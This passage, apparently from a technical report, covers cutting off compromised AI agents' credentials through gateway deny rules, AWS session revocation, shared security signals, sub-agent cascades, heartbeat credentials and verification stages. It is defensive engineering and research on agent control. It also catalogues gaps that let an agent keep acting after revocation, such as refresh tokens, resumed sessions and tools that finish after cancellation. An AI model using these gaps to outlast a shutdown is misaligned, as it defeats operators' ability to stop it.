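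RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for token revocation, lets a client cancel its own token by sending it to the authorization server. This works for an application that is logging out, but a hijacked agent is unlikely to send in its token, and the operator may not have a copy. The authorization server therefore needs an administrative control that revokes everything issued to a named agent. Under RFC 7009, a success reply is also weak evidence that a token was revoked, because the server gives the same reply for a token it doesn't recognise.

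Some agents also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived token that they exchange for new access tokens. Under RFC 7009, a server that revokes a refresh token should also revoke the access tokens issued under the same authorization, if it can revoke access tokens. When an operator revokes an access token, the server can choose whether to revoke the refresh token too. An operator who revokes only the access token may therefore leave the agent able to get another.

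Binding a token to the agent's certificate, as RFC 8705 allows, doesn't stop the agent itself from using the token after the CA revokes the certificate, because the hash recorded with the token still matches. Binding helps indirectly when certificates are short-lived. After the agent renews its certificate, a token bound to the old certificate won't match on a connection that uses the new one. An agent that switches certificates every two and a half minutes must ask for a new token just as often, and the authorization server can refuse. The old token still works on a connection opened with the old certificate, which is another reason to close that connection.

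### How AWS denies credentials by their issue time

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, can cut off temporary credentials without a list of tokens. A program receives these credentials when it takes on an AWS role, which is a named set of permissions. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke them before they expire, but AWS checks their permissions on every use, so the operator changes what they permit instead.

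According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, when an operator revokes a role's active sessions, AWS attaches to the role a policy that denies every action on every resource. The policy applies only to credentials issued before a cut-off time, which AWS sets about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that start while the policy is still propagating.

Credentials issued after the cut-off still work, so an agent that can still take on the role can get working ones after waiting only about half a minute. The operator should therefore remove the agent's ability to take on the role before revoking its sessions. Revoking them again later moves the cut-off forward and invalidates any credentials issued in between.

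AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that the change may also take a few minutes to reach every service. At two calls a second, an agent could make 360 calls during a three-minute delay. Waiting for the credentials to expire would usually allow many more. Role credentials last one hour by default and 12 hours at most, according to a post on AWS's security blog, and at that rate an agent could make 86,400 calls in 12 hours.

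The policy affects everyone who uses the role, so 100 agents that share one role would all lose access. To deny a single agent, the operator needs to identify its sessions. Session names can change when an agent switches roles, but AWS supports a "source identity" that nobody can change once it is set and that carries over to later roles. The company should give each agent its own source identity before an incident. It should also write an explicit denial, because an agent whose permissions are removed still has any access that a storage bucket's own policy grants.

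AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* describes a related procedure for human users. It assumes that a deny-all policy is already in place and recommends automating as many of the steps as possible. Both practices suit agents too. After a false alarm, someone may have to clear the cache of AWS's command-line tool, because the tool can otherwise keep using the denied credentials until they expire.

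A company can use the same method at its own gateway if its tokens include their issue time. The gateway stores one cut-off time for each agent and refuses tokens issued before then, including any the operator doesn't know about. As with AWS, the authorization server must stop issuing new tokens first.

### The cut-off procedure

For an agent that reaches most of its tools through a gateway, the steps should run in this order.

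1. **Deny the agent at the gateway.** The rule should name the agent and not its certificate's serial number, which changes at every renewal. It must also cover resumed connections, where the agent shows no certificate.
2. **Close its connections.** This includes connections to the authorization server and to any tool that the agent reaches directly.
3. **Invalidate its resumption tickets.** Every server that issued tickets to the agent has to do this.
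4. **Revoke its refresh tokens.** The authorization server should also stop accepting the agent's certificate, or the agent can use it to get new access tokens.
5. **Deal with its access tokens.** The operator revokes tokens that services look up, and puts a deny rule or a cut-off time at each service that accepts self-contained ones. Cloud credentials belong in this step too.
6. **Refuse renewal.** The CA stops renewing the agent's certificate and revokes the current one.
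7. **Stop the process.** The platform should first save a list of the agent's unfinished calls.

If the operator closes the connections before denying the agent, the agent can reconnect immediately and continue. If the gateway cancels tickets while a connection is still open, it may issue another ticket on that connection. If the operator revokes access tokens before refresh tokens, the agent can get a new access token in between, and the operator may have to revoke access tokens again. Software can send all the commands within a second or two, but it should repeat step 5 once the authorization server confirms step 4.

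The operator should usually not stop the process first, because the credentials would still work for a restarted copy or a thief, and the operator may lose the record of what the agent was doing. But if the agent can do damage without the gateway, as a coding agent can if it runs commands on its own machine, the operator should stop it or cut off its network access immediately, then work through the other steps.

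### What a stop command leaves running

The last step is less reliable than it sounds. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop and calls its tools. Frameworks offer commands to cancel a run or set a deadline. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these commands prevent further effects in six open-source frameworks.

Khan, an independent researcher, wrote small programs for the tests, which used no AI model. In each program, a tool recorded when its action became irrevocable. The program cancelled the run, or let a deadline pass, while the tool was working. The test counted as a failure if the action took place after the caller was told that the run had stopped.

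| Framework | Cancelled during a tool call on a worker thread | Cancelled during an asynchronous tool call | Deadline passed during a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | action took place | stopped | action took place |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | action took place | no result | stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | action took place | stopped | action took place |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | action took place | stopped | stopped for asynchronous tools; refused to set a deadline on others |
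| CrewAI | action took place | no result | caller waited past the deadline and the action took place |
| LangGraph.js | not applicable | action took place | action took place |

In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a worker thread finished its action after the cancellation. A worker thread runs alongside the main program, and cancelling the main task doesn't interrupt it. An asynchronous tool regularly returns control to the main program, which can then stop it. Cancellation stopped asynchronous tools in all three Python frameworks for which there was a result. An operator who sees only "cancelled" can't tell which kind of tool was running.

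Khan ranks late actions after a cancellation below some other failures because each involves only the call in progress. For the invoice agent, however, that call may be a payment. The tests show that the fault exists in particular software versions, but they don't measure how often it happens. Khan also found two public user reports of the fault. One describes a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after a cancellation or a timeout, although the timeout test on LlamaIndex did not show the fault.

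Pausing an agent while a clerk investigates has a similar weakness. In all five frameworks that can pause for human approval, an action in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause, so rejecting the request came too late to prevent it. Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the pause took place, while none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did.

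When live models chose the actions, the same thing happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan had picked three tasks likely to provoke it, and one of the four models was GPT-4o, from 2024. On more natural customer-service tasks, models mostly made their changes one at a time. The rate in ordinary use is therefore unknown and probably depends heavily on the task.

Moving to a sturdier platform solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each step of a long job so the job can survive a crash. A tool that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, but one that didn't report back completed its action. Developers can improve their tools by having them check for cancellation immediately before committing an action.

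Khan proposes a separate program, SoundGate, that must approve every action before it happens and refuses actions from a cancelled run. In Khan's tests, it blocked every failure the study had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if every action passes through it, and Khan both built and evaluated it. SoundGate is similar to the "fence" that Zhu and Wang tested for long-running agents, and both put the final check outside the agent's own software.

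### Calls and payments already under way

The gateway's deny rule blocks only calls that the gateway hasn't yet accepted. If the payment tool takes three seconds to process each request and the agent sends two a second without waiting for replies, the tool will already have about six requests in progress when the rule takes effect. Closing the agent's connection to the gateway doesn't cancel them, because the gateway forwarded them to the tool over a separate connection.

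The usual way to close an HTTP/2 connection can let in even more requests. Under the rule quoted in a feature request to nginx, a widely used web server, a server first announces that it will shut down, allows at least one round trip for requests already on their way, and then sends a final notice. This avoids losing requests during routine maintenance, but the company wants to block a suspect agent's last requests. If the deny rule is already in place, the gateway refuses them however it closes the connection.

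Queued work should be checked when it leaves the queue. Each payment order should name the agent that placed it, and the payment tool should check whether that agent's credentials have been revoked just before it sends the money. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, go further and make the check part of the operation that commits the action. If the two were separate, a revocation could arrive between them and fail to stop the payment.

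Rolling an agent back to an earlier version may restore permissions that have since been revoked. Zhu and Wang's design therefore treats a restored agent as a new one that needs new authorization, even if its files are identical to the old version's. Their prototype made the intended decision in all 64 test replays, but it doesn't verify who is calling, so the tests cover only the decision rules.

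Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. Suppose the agent marks an invoice as paid in one call and schedules the payment in the next. If the gateway blocks the agent between the two calls, the company's books will show a payment that the supplier never receives. The payment tool can avoid this by offering a single call that makes both changes or neither. Otherwise a clerk needs a list of half-finished invoices to complete or reverse by hand.

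The opposite error, repeating an action, can occur when the company clears the agent and resumes its work. In Khan's tests, both versions of LangGraph restarted the interrupted step and repeated an action. LlamaIndex and the frameworks from Microsoft and OpenAI kept a record of completed work and didn't repeat it. Whichever framework the company uses, the payment tool should require a unique number for each payment and reject any number it has already processed.

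### A timeline for the invoice agent

Suppose a monitoring rule triggers the cut-off at 14:00:00. At 13:59, the agent renewed its five-minute certificate, opened a new connection and collected a 15-minute access token. It also holds a one-day refresh token from 08:00, when a finance clerk authorised the agent to schedule payments. It reads scanned invoices from an AWS storage bucket without going through the gateway, using one-hour credentials obtained at 13:50. The delays in the table are invented.

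| What the agent has | Seconds left at 14:00:00 | What ends it | Seconds after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to call tools through the gateway | no limit | deny rule at the gateway | 1 |
| Open connection | no limit | gateway closes it | 2 |
| Resumption ticket | 604,740 | gateway refuses it | 3 |
| Refresh token | 64,800 | authorization server revokes it | 5 |
| Access token | 840 | cut-off time at each service | 6 |
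| AWS credentials | 3,000 | AWS denies sessions issued before the cut-off | 10, plus up to 180 for the policy to spread |
| Certificate | 240 | CA revokes it and refuses renewal | 12 |
| Running process | no limit | platform stops it | 15 |
| Payment orders in the queue | 14,400, until the 18:00 bank run | payment tool cancels them | 60 |

The agent can make two more calls through the gateway. Anyone with a copy of its AWS credentials can keep reading invoices for up to 190 seconds, or 380 reads at two per second, because those reads don't go through the gateway. Routing them through it would bring them under the one-second rule.

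If the operator had revoked only the access token, the agent could have used its refresh token to get a new access token. The new one would have lasted 900 seconds, a minute longer than the one it replaced.

Relying on certificate expiry alone could have been far worse. The certificate would have expired after 240 seconds, but unless the servers checked its dates again, the agent could have resumed its connections with session tickets. It could then have used the refresh token for 64,800 seconds and its last access token for another 900. That is enough time for 131,400 calls in just over 18 hours, although the certificate was meant to last five minutes.

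## Carrying a revocation to other services and to sub-agents

The invoice company can cut its agent off within seconds at the gateway, the authorization server and the payment tool because it runs all three. It has less control over other companies' services. Suppose the agent also uses a supplier portal to look up bank details. At 11:00 the portal accepts a login from the company's authorization server and opens its own eight-hour session. If at 14:00 the company revokes every credential it has issued, the portal session still has five hours left, enough for anyone who holds it to make 36,000 calls at two per second. Sub-agents the invoice agent started may also keep working with credentials that nobody has revoked.

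### Telling another service that access has ended

The OpenID Foundation (2025), which sets standards for online identity, approved three specifications for sharing security updates between services on 16 September 2025. It says that services relying on another organisation's login previously had no way to receive these updates after the login, even though sessions often lasted days or weeks. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) covers how to deliver the updates. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines updates about sessions and credentials, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) defines updates about accounts.

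In SSF, the system that reports an event is the transmitter, and the service that gets the report is the receiver. Here the company's authorization server is the transmitter and the portal is the receiver.

1. The portal reads the transmitter's configuration, which gives the location of its public signing keys, and the two sides set up a stream of events.
2. When the company revokes the agent's access, the authorization server creates a security event token, a signed message about one event.
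3. The server delivers the message. With push delivery, it sends the message to an address that the portal chose. With poll delivery, the portal collects waiting messages from an address at the server.
4. The portal checks the signature, the sender and the intended receiver. It then looks for matching sessions and ends them.

A pushed message normally arrives within moments, while a portal that polls once a minute may get it 60 seconds late.

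The table shows a session-revoked event for the invoice agent, with invented values. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the event, and *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines the message that carries it. Times are in seconds since the start of 1970.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
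|---|---|---|
| typ | secevent+jwt | Marks the message as a security event, so that no service mistakes it for an access token |
| iss | the company's authorization server | Identifies the sender |
| jti | event-48213 | Identifies this message |
| iat | 1791381606 | Time of the message, 14:00:06 UTC on 7 October 2026 |
| aud | the supplier portal | Identifies the intended receiver |
| txn | incident-0917 | Links all messages that have the same cause |
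| sub_id | application: invoice-agent-07; tenant: the invoice company | Identifies whose access has ended |
| events | session-revoked | Type of event |
| event_timestamp | 1791381605 | Time of the revocation, one second earlier |
| initiating_entity | policy | Shows that a rule, and not an administrator or user, started it |
| reason_admin | en: "Payment to unlisted account" | Explanation for the portal's log |

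The subject field, sub_id, determines which sessions the portal should close. This event contains no session number, so it applies to every session that matches both the agent and the company. If the company had included one, the event would have covered only that session, and the agent could have continued in another.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues count "robotic" principals among the possible subjects, but their standard subject fields don't include one for an agent. A company could add one, but receivers must ignore fields they don't understand, so an older portal might read only the tenant field and close all of the company's sessions. If the company marked the new field as critical, a receiver that couldn't process it would have to discard the whole event, and the agent's session would stay open. Identifying the agent as an application avoids both problems.

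Other events cover access that outlasts a session. CAEP's credential-change event can report that an X.509 certificate has been revoked and give its issuer and serial number. CAEP's list of credential types leaves out API keys and access tokens, so the two companies would have to agree on names for those. RISC includes an account-disabled event, which can give hijacking as the reason, and an account-enabled event. These two events suit a suspension that the company expects to lift once a clerk has telephoned the supplier.

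A risk-level-change event reports that a subject's risk is now low, medium or high. CAEP doesn't define the three levels, so the companies need to agree in advance on what the portal will do when the agent's risk becomes high. If the portal also sends CAEP's session-established event whenever the agent signs in, the company will already have a list of outside sessions when it needs to close them.

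SSF's main weakness is that it doesn't oblige the portal to act. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment choose how to process events, from treating them as information to mandatory enforcement. The company should get a written commitment that the portal will end matching sessions within a stated time. Proof that an event was delivered also doesn't show that the portal enforced it, a gap that Liu and colleagues examined in tool gateways.

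Missing events are harder to notice. Some streams start with no subjects, and the portal must add each agent before it can receive events about that agent. A sub-agent that started work at noon may still not have been added by 14:00. A portal that receives no events also can't tell whether there were none to send or the stream is broken. SSF includes a verification event for testing the connection. The portal could request one every minute and block agent sessions if none arrives.

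Two products that both support CAEP may not work together. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page, the interoperability profile is still an implementer's draft. The company should test a real revocation with each partner before relying on the stream.

### What Microsoft's continuous access evaluation covers

Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, uses continuous access evaluation (CAE), a mechanism based on CAEP. CAE addresses the problem of tokens that services validate locally. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), Entra usually checks its access policies only when it issues a token.

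Microsoft first tried shorter token lifetimes, but found that they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk. With Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), Entra can notify a service to stop accepting a user's tokens, for example because someone has compromised the account or an administrator has disabled it. The service can also notify Entra of changes, such as a new network location. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

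Programs sign in to Entra with workload identities, for which CAE covers much less. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* lists three events that lead to revocation: an administrator disables the program's identity, an administrator deletes it, or Microsoft's risk detection rates it as high risk. CAE for workloads works only on requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to email, files and other Microsoft 365 data. It supports applications that a company registers for its own use, but not managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft's cloud handles for the program.

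If the invoice agent reads suppliers' emails through Graph, CAE can cut off that access, but not the agent's access to the company's own payment tool. If the agent runs under a managed identity, CAE won't cut off its access to the emails either.

Microsoft gives 24-hour tokens to workloads that use CAE, because the service keeps checking the tokens during that time. The revocation signal matters much more with these tokens, because if it never reached the service, the invoice agent could use one for up to a day instead of the 15 minutes its usual token lasts.

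Microsoft also has a separate identity type for agents. Its *Conditional Access (CA)* notes list access policies for these identities as a public preview, and blocking is the only control available for non-human identities. Conditional Access policies apply when Entra issues a token, so blocking an agent may not end its access under a token it already holds.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) found CAE's coverage of activity considerably worse than Microsoft describes, so Microsoft 365 users also have reason to check it themselves. An operator can do this by disabling a test agent's identity and timing how long each service keeps accepting its token.

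### Ordering another server to revoke everything

With shared signals, the receiver decides how to respond. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) instead proposes a direct order to revoke a user's tokens. A security tool sends the order to the other organisation's authorization server, identifying the user in the same format as an SSF subject. The tool doesn't need a copy of any token, as it would under the OAuth standard for revoking a single token.

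The server must revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing more tokens. It should also invalidate access tokens, but Parecki makes this optional because services may accept self-contained tokens without checking them with the server.

The success reply, HTTP 204, means only that the server has accepted the request and begun processing it. A server can send this reply even if it has no way to revoke access tokens. Incident software that takes the reply to mean revocation is complete might close the case while the invoice agent's token is valid for another 15 minutes.

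The server may send a session-revoked event to callers that need confirmation once it has revoked all the user's tokens and started to require a new login. This event is also optional, and the server's published metadata has no field that shows whether the server offers it. Without the event, the operator should treat the revocation as incomplete until the longest-lived access token has expired.

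The design assumes that tokens belong to a person, which causes two problems with agents. The first is that requiring a new login keeps out a thief who lacks the user's password, but the invoice agent can log in again in milliseconds with its certificate, so the server must also refuse that agent's logins. The second is that the agent got its refresh token through a finance clerk's authorisation. If the server records the token under the clerk's name, the revocation order will log the clerk out and may stop every other agent the clerk authorised.

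An attacker who could send these revocation requests could lock out many users at once, so Parecki recommends using a credential that permits only those requests and limiting which users each sender may name. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, and Parecki's latest draft expired in August 2026. For now, a company could use it only with partners that agree to implement it.

### Following a chain of sub-agents

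Revoking the invoice agent everywhere does not revoke its sub-agents, which have their own certificates. The simplest remedy is a cascade, in which the operator revokes the parent, finds and revokes every agent to which the parent delegated authority, and repeats the process for each of those agents until no descendants remain.

A cascade takes longer if the revocation has to pass from level to level. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) includes a simulation in which an attacker compromises a payment agent in a group of ten with three levels of delegation. The network delay was ten time steps, and agents kept acting while the revocation spread. Each agent had a 50% chance of acting in each step, so ten agents would complete about 50 actions during one delay. Results varied between runs, partly because agents used up a fixed allowance of actions at different times. Such an allowance is a useful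 backstop because it limits an agent even if the revocation never arrives.

If each level at the invoice company added five seconds, third-level agents would stop after 15 seconds and could each make 30 calls first. The company can avoid this delay by sending the order to every relying party at once, but it needs a current list of descendants. If an order that travels down the chain gets lost, the agent that should have received it keeps working, and so does every agent below it.

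### Withdrawing one delegation

A cascade can also stop agents that should keep working. Suppose the invoice agent and an expenses agent both use a document reader, and the reader uses a translation agent. If the company withdraws only the invoice agent's delegation to the reader, a cascade will stop the reader and the translator, so the expenses agent will fail too.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking the delegation and not the agent. They represent agents as points in a graph and delegations as arrows, or edges, between them. The arrows start from roots, which relying parties already trust. An agent has authority as long as at least one valid path leads to it from a root. If someone withdraws edge *e* from graph *G*, the agents that should lose authority are

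*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

where reach means the set of agents that a path from a root can reach. In the example, *T* is empty, because the reader still has a path through the expenses agent and the translator has one through the reader. If the invoice agent had been the reader's only parent, both would lose authority. If another company ran the translator, a cascade confined to the invoice company's own systems would miss it.

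The company has to calculate the set separately for each permission, because the reader might get access to payment files only from the invoice agent and access to receipts from the expenses agent. The formula assumes that one parent's approval is enough, so it gives wrong answers where the company requires two.

The formula leaves the reader running even if it is halfway through a job for a hijacked invoice agent. Zhu and Wang's design for long-running agents lets such work continue only after the system reauthorises it under the remaining authority. The company would need a similar check, or the reader could finish the invoice agent's last request under the expenses agent's authority.

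Liu and colleagues tested VERA by running 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. An agent had more than one parent in 13 of the combinations, and organisations shared an agent in eight. The researchers then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation. An ordinary cascade stopped the right set of agents in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade confined to one organisation did so in 49%. In all 320 cases where a shared agent still had another valid parent, the ordinary cascade stopped that agent.

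VERA was right in all 1,960 cases, as expected, because its formula also defined the right answer. The other methods' error rates are more useful, although they depend on workflows the researchers designed. The researchers also extracted 47 workflow graphs from public LangGraph applications and found a step with more than one parent in 31. Those graphs show routes the code allows rather than delegations that happened, so it remains unknown how often the problem occurs in live systems.

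When a company withdraws several delegations at once, its incident-response software should remove all the withdrawn edges before calculating which agents to stop. If the company withdraws the reader from both the invoice agent and the expenses agent, software that considers each withdrawal separately will find another path both times and stop nothing. In random test graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

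The calculation took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signed evidence took about 464 milliseconds, but a service does this once per revocation, not on every call.

VERA leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems. A service that misses an update will keep accepting the agent. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for a number of calls equal to the call rate times the sum of the stored authority's lifetime and the delivery delay. With a five-minute lifetime and a one-minute delay, an agent that makes two calls a second could make 720 calls after it is revoked.

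### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

Cascades and VERA both rely on a revocation reaching the right service. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), a sub-agent instead loses access when messages from its parent stop.

1. The parent creates a key for the sub-agent and issues a credential that contains a hash of the parent's heartbeat key and the sub-agent's name.
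2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat, a 168-byte message that includes the number of the current ten-second interval.
3. When the sub-agent calls a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures, the hash and the heartbeat's age. It refuses a heartbeat that is more than three intervals old.

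The service needs only a stored copy of the parent's public key and a clock, so it can make these checks even when it can't reach the issuer. The operator revokes every descendant by stopping the parent's heartbeats. The longest delay is the sum of the maximum heartbeat age, the interval between heartbeats and any clock error. With the recommended settings and one second of clock error, that is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds, enough time for 82 calls by each sub-agent that works at the invoice agent's rate.

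Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds, compared with 40 seconds from the formula without clock error. In a test with 49 agents on four levels and a 20-second limit, stopping the root agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. A smaller test on three levels took 8.16 seconds, exceeding its 8-second limit.

Another test used five sub-agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. After Deochake stopped their parent, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. The model's age matters little here because the service refuses the calls whatever the model tries. In a further test, an agent told to ignore authentication errors made ten more attempts, all of which failed.

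The paper's headline improvement is 90-fold when 40 seconds is compared with a one-hour token, but 7.5-fold when it is compared with a five-minute certificate. A deny rule at the company's own gateway is even faster, so heartbeats are most useful where a service may lose contact with the gateway or the issuer.

Losing one heartbeat does no harm if the sub-agent has a recent one, because the service accepts the older message for another few intervals. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals and found that when 10% of heartbeats were lost, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. Deochake explains that a sub-agent is refused only after missing four heartbeats in a row, but that would account for only 0.01% of requests. Most of the other refusals probably happened at start-up, when about ten of the 100 sub-agents would miss their first heartbeat and have no older one to use.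 Those refusals would make up 0.1% of all requests. A company that constantly starts sub-agents for two-minute tasks would see more of them than the simulation suggests.

If an interruption lasts longer, services refuse all of the parent's sub-agents after about 40 seconds without heartbeats, even if nobody has revoked anything. The same happens if the parent crashes or takes a minute to restart. Sending heartbeats over two separate routes reduces the risk without slowing revocation. The parent can also issue heartbeats in advance, but a supply for three extra intervals would let each sub-agent work for about 70 seconds after the parent stops, enough time for about 140 calls.

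The design also makes it hard to revoke one sub-agent while its siblings continue. In Deochake's method, the parent stops sending heartbeats to that sub-agent. But every sub-agent gets the same heartbeat, so the excluded one can keep working if a sibling passes on a copy. This would happen automatically under one of the paper's delivery options, in which agents forward heartbeats to one another. The operator should also block the sub-agent at each service.

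A service needs to check the heartbeat at every level above an agent. As written, Deochake's procedure checks only the immediate parent's heartbeat, so a third-level agent would pass after the root had stopped if its own parent was still running. The paper also suggests giving tokens a 24-hour lifetime because heartbeats limit their use. A service that validates the token but doesn't check heartbeats would then accept it until it expired, even if the heartbeats had stopped.

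Cancelling the parent may also fail to stop its heartbeats, because a heartbeat loop on a worker thread might keep running, as tools did in Khan's tests. Running the loop in a separate process that the operator controls would be safer. If an attacker copies the parent's heartbeat key, stopping the parent doesn't help, because the attacker can sign new heartbeats. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware, and using ordinary revocation messages if someone still steals it.

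Zhu and Wang, whose design covers agents that copy or replace themselves, accept heartbeats as an efficient way to cut off a whole line of agents if the timing assumptions hold. The invoice company could reasonably record all delegations, use a cascade when an agent is compromised, and withdraw a single delegation when it is only ending a working relationship. Heartbeats are worth adding for sub-agents that can reach services without going through the gateway.

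### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent with access to its customers' systems. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to get into those systems. According to Okta's *Are you AI-ready?*, the breach exposed more than 700 companies in ten days. Okta sells identity software and uses the case to argue for revocation across organisations, so its account has a commercial purpose.

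Okta's main point is that each organisation validates credentials separately. If one customer had noticed the theft and revoked Drift's access, it would have protected its own data, but every other customer would have continued to accept the stolen tokens. Shared signals could carry a warning to the others within minutes, but only if the organisations had set up streams beforehand and agreed to act on warnings.

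The Drift case also shows when withdrawing a single delegation is not enough. Each customer had its own delegation to Drift, so withdrawing one under VERA's formula would correctly leave the others in place. But when thieves hold the shared agent's tokens, every customer has to stop accepting them. Liu and colleagues likewise treat revoking the whole agent as the right response to a stolen key.

Key-bound tokens or heartbeat credentials would have stopped a thief who had only the tokens, but not necessarily an intruder who controlled the vendor's servers and could use the keys there. Delivering revocations faster shortens only the time after somebody notices the theft. If detection takes nine days, cutting delivery from an hour to a minute saves 59 minutes.

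## Checking that a revocation took effect

The invoice agent's operator will probably see several success messages soon after ordering a revocation. Each message confirms only one step, and the agent may still be scheduling payments when the last one arrives. To check that the revocation worked, the operator needs evidence from the gateways and the tools behind them.

### What a success message covers

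*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires an authorization server to invalidate a token immediately, but notes that in practice the invalidation may reach some servers before others. The caller can't tell from the HTTP 200 success reply whether it has reached all of them.

Pushed security events have a similar gap. In *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, Backman, Jones and colleagues tell a receiver to reply with HTTP 202 as soon as it has validated and stored an event, and to process it further afterwards. The receiver can't rely on the sender to resend the event after that reply, so an event lost between the receiver and a gateway may stay lost.

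In a live service, the gap can last many minutes. Leon (2026) measured it in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, published by the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The delay ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of about 16. The invoice agent could attempt 2,760 calls in 23 minutes, although many would fail because the deletion reached Google's servers at different times. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

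Google told users in its console that a deleted key could no longer make requests, but deleted keys kept working for a time. Google first declined to fix this delay, then reopened the report as an urgent bug on 22 May 2026, so the delay may have changed since. Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds, which shows why a company should test each type of credential separately.

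### Six stages from the issuer to the prevented effect

Liu and colleagues specify which of their six stages an operator must confirm before calling a revocation complete.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1, queued | The sender has stored a signed event for delivery |
| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed that the event arrived |
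| C3, persisted | The receiver has verified the event and stored it durably |
| C4, gateway enforced | Every gateway assigned to the receiver has saved the denial and issued a receipt |
| C5, effect prevented | No call through those gateways has taken effect during a stated observation period |

For a delegation *e* and an observation period *W*, the rule is

Complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) and, for every gateway *g*, both C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)

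C1 to C3 aren't in the formula, though they help an engineer find where a delivery failed. The evidence for C5 has to come from the tools, because a faulty gateway might report refusing a call that it let through.

Records of C0 to C3 are not enough to show that a revocation took effect. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 but different outcomes. In the first, every gateway saves the denial and refuses every call. In the second, a receiver fails to pass the event to one gateway, and a payment goes through. Software that has only the records up to C3 must report the same result for both. If it reports "complete", it is wrong about the second, and if it never does, it can't certify the first.

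Better software can't solve this without evidence from C4 and C5 or a stronger guarantee about the system, such as gateways that fail closed when they lose contact with the receiver.

### Breaking one link on purpose

Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 AWS machines in one region. Eight gateways controlled access to a file service and a database. When a session ended, Keycloak, an open-source identity server, pushed a signed CAEP event to two receivers, and each receiver passed it to four of the gateways.

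The researchers prepared 225 calls that would each create a file or add a database row, and distributed them among the gateways in turn. Receiver A's gateways got 113 calls and receiver B's got 112. To create the fault, the researchers added a firewall rule that blocked only receiver B's traffic to its gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the gateways could still accept calls and reach the tools.

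The test ran in 30 blocks. Each block contained a normal delivery, a faulted delivery and a recovery after the researchers removed the firewall rule. They counted the files and rows at the services themselves.

With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225 calls in every block. With the fault, receiver B returned HTTP 202 and stored the event, but its gateways allowed all 112 of their calls (49.78% of the calls in every block), and each one took effect. During recovery, the four gateways issued their receipts and no calls got through. A second set of 30 blocks on 16 newly provisioned machines gave the same counts.

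The 49.78% follows from the experiment's layout. If receiver B had served only one gateway, the figure would have been about 12%. The experiment doesn't show how often such faults happen in real deployments. It also doesn't measure the speed of revocation, because the researchers waited for the gateways to reach the expected state before sending the calls.

The tests used one version of Keycloak, whose event-sending feature was experimental. The researchers wrote both the gateways and the adapter that turned Keycloak's event into a denial. They partly addressed this by repeating the test with OPA, an independently developed policy engine, and a different tool for creating the fault. Again, 112 of 225 calls took effect, but this test ran on one machine and still used an adapter the researchers had written.

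### What a live agent did after revocation

The 225 calls were fixed in advance, whereas a real agent reacts to a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a public set of tasks that test how agents use tools. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and worked on ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its access after its first tool call finished but before it saw the result.

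In 20 runs where the event was delivered normally, the gateway refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. In 20 runs where the event reached the receivers but not the gateway, the gateway allowed all 344 later calls, which caused 145 changes to files or the database.

The ratio of 344 to 31 doesn't measure the harm that a failed revocation causes, since an agent that keeps getting refusals has less reason to continue. The agent also completed only four of 60 tasks, even though 20 of the runs had no revocation. Some failures were to be expected because the researchers cut off its access partway through a third of the runs, but the results are still better evidence about attempted calls than about agents doing useful work.

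In three runs with normal delivery and two with the fault, the agent made no calls after the revocation. An operator watching only the agent's activity in those five runs could not have told whether the revocation had worked. If a suspect agent stops making calls after a revocation, the operator still has to check the gateways.

### Rules that declare success too early

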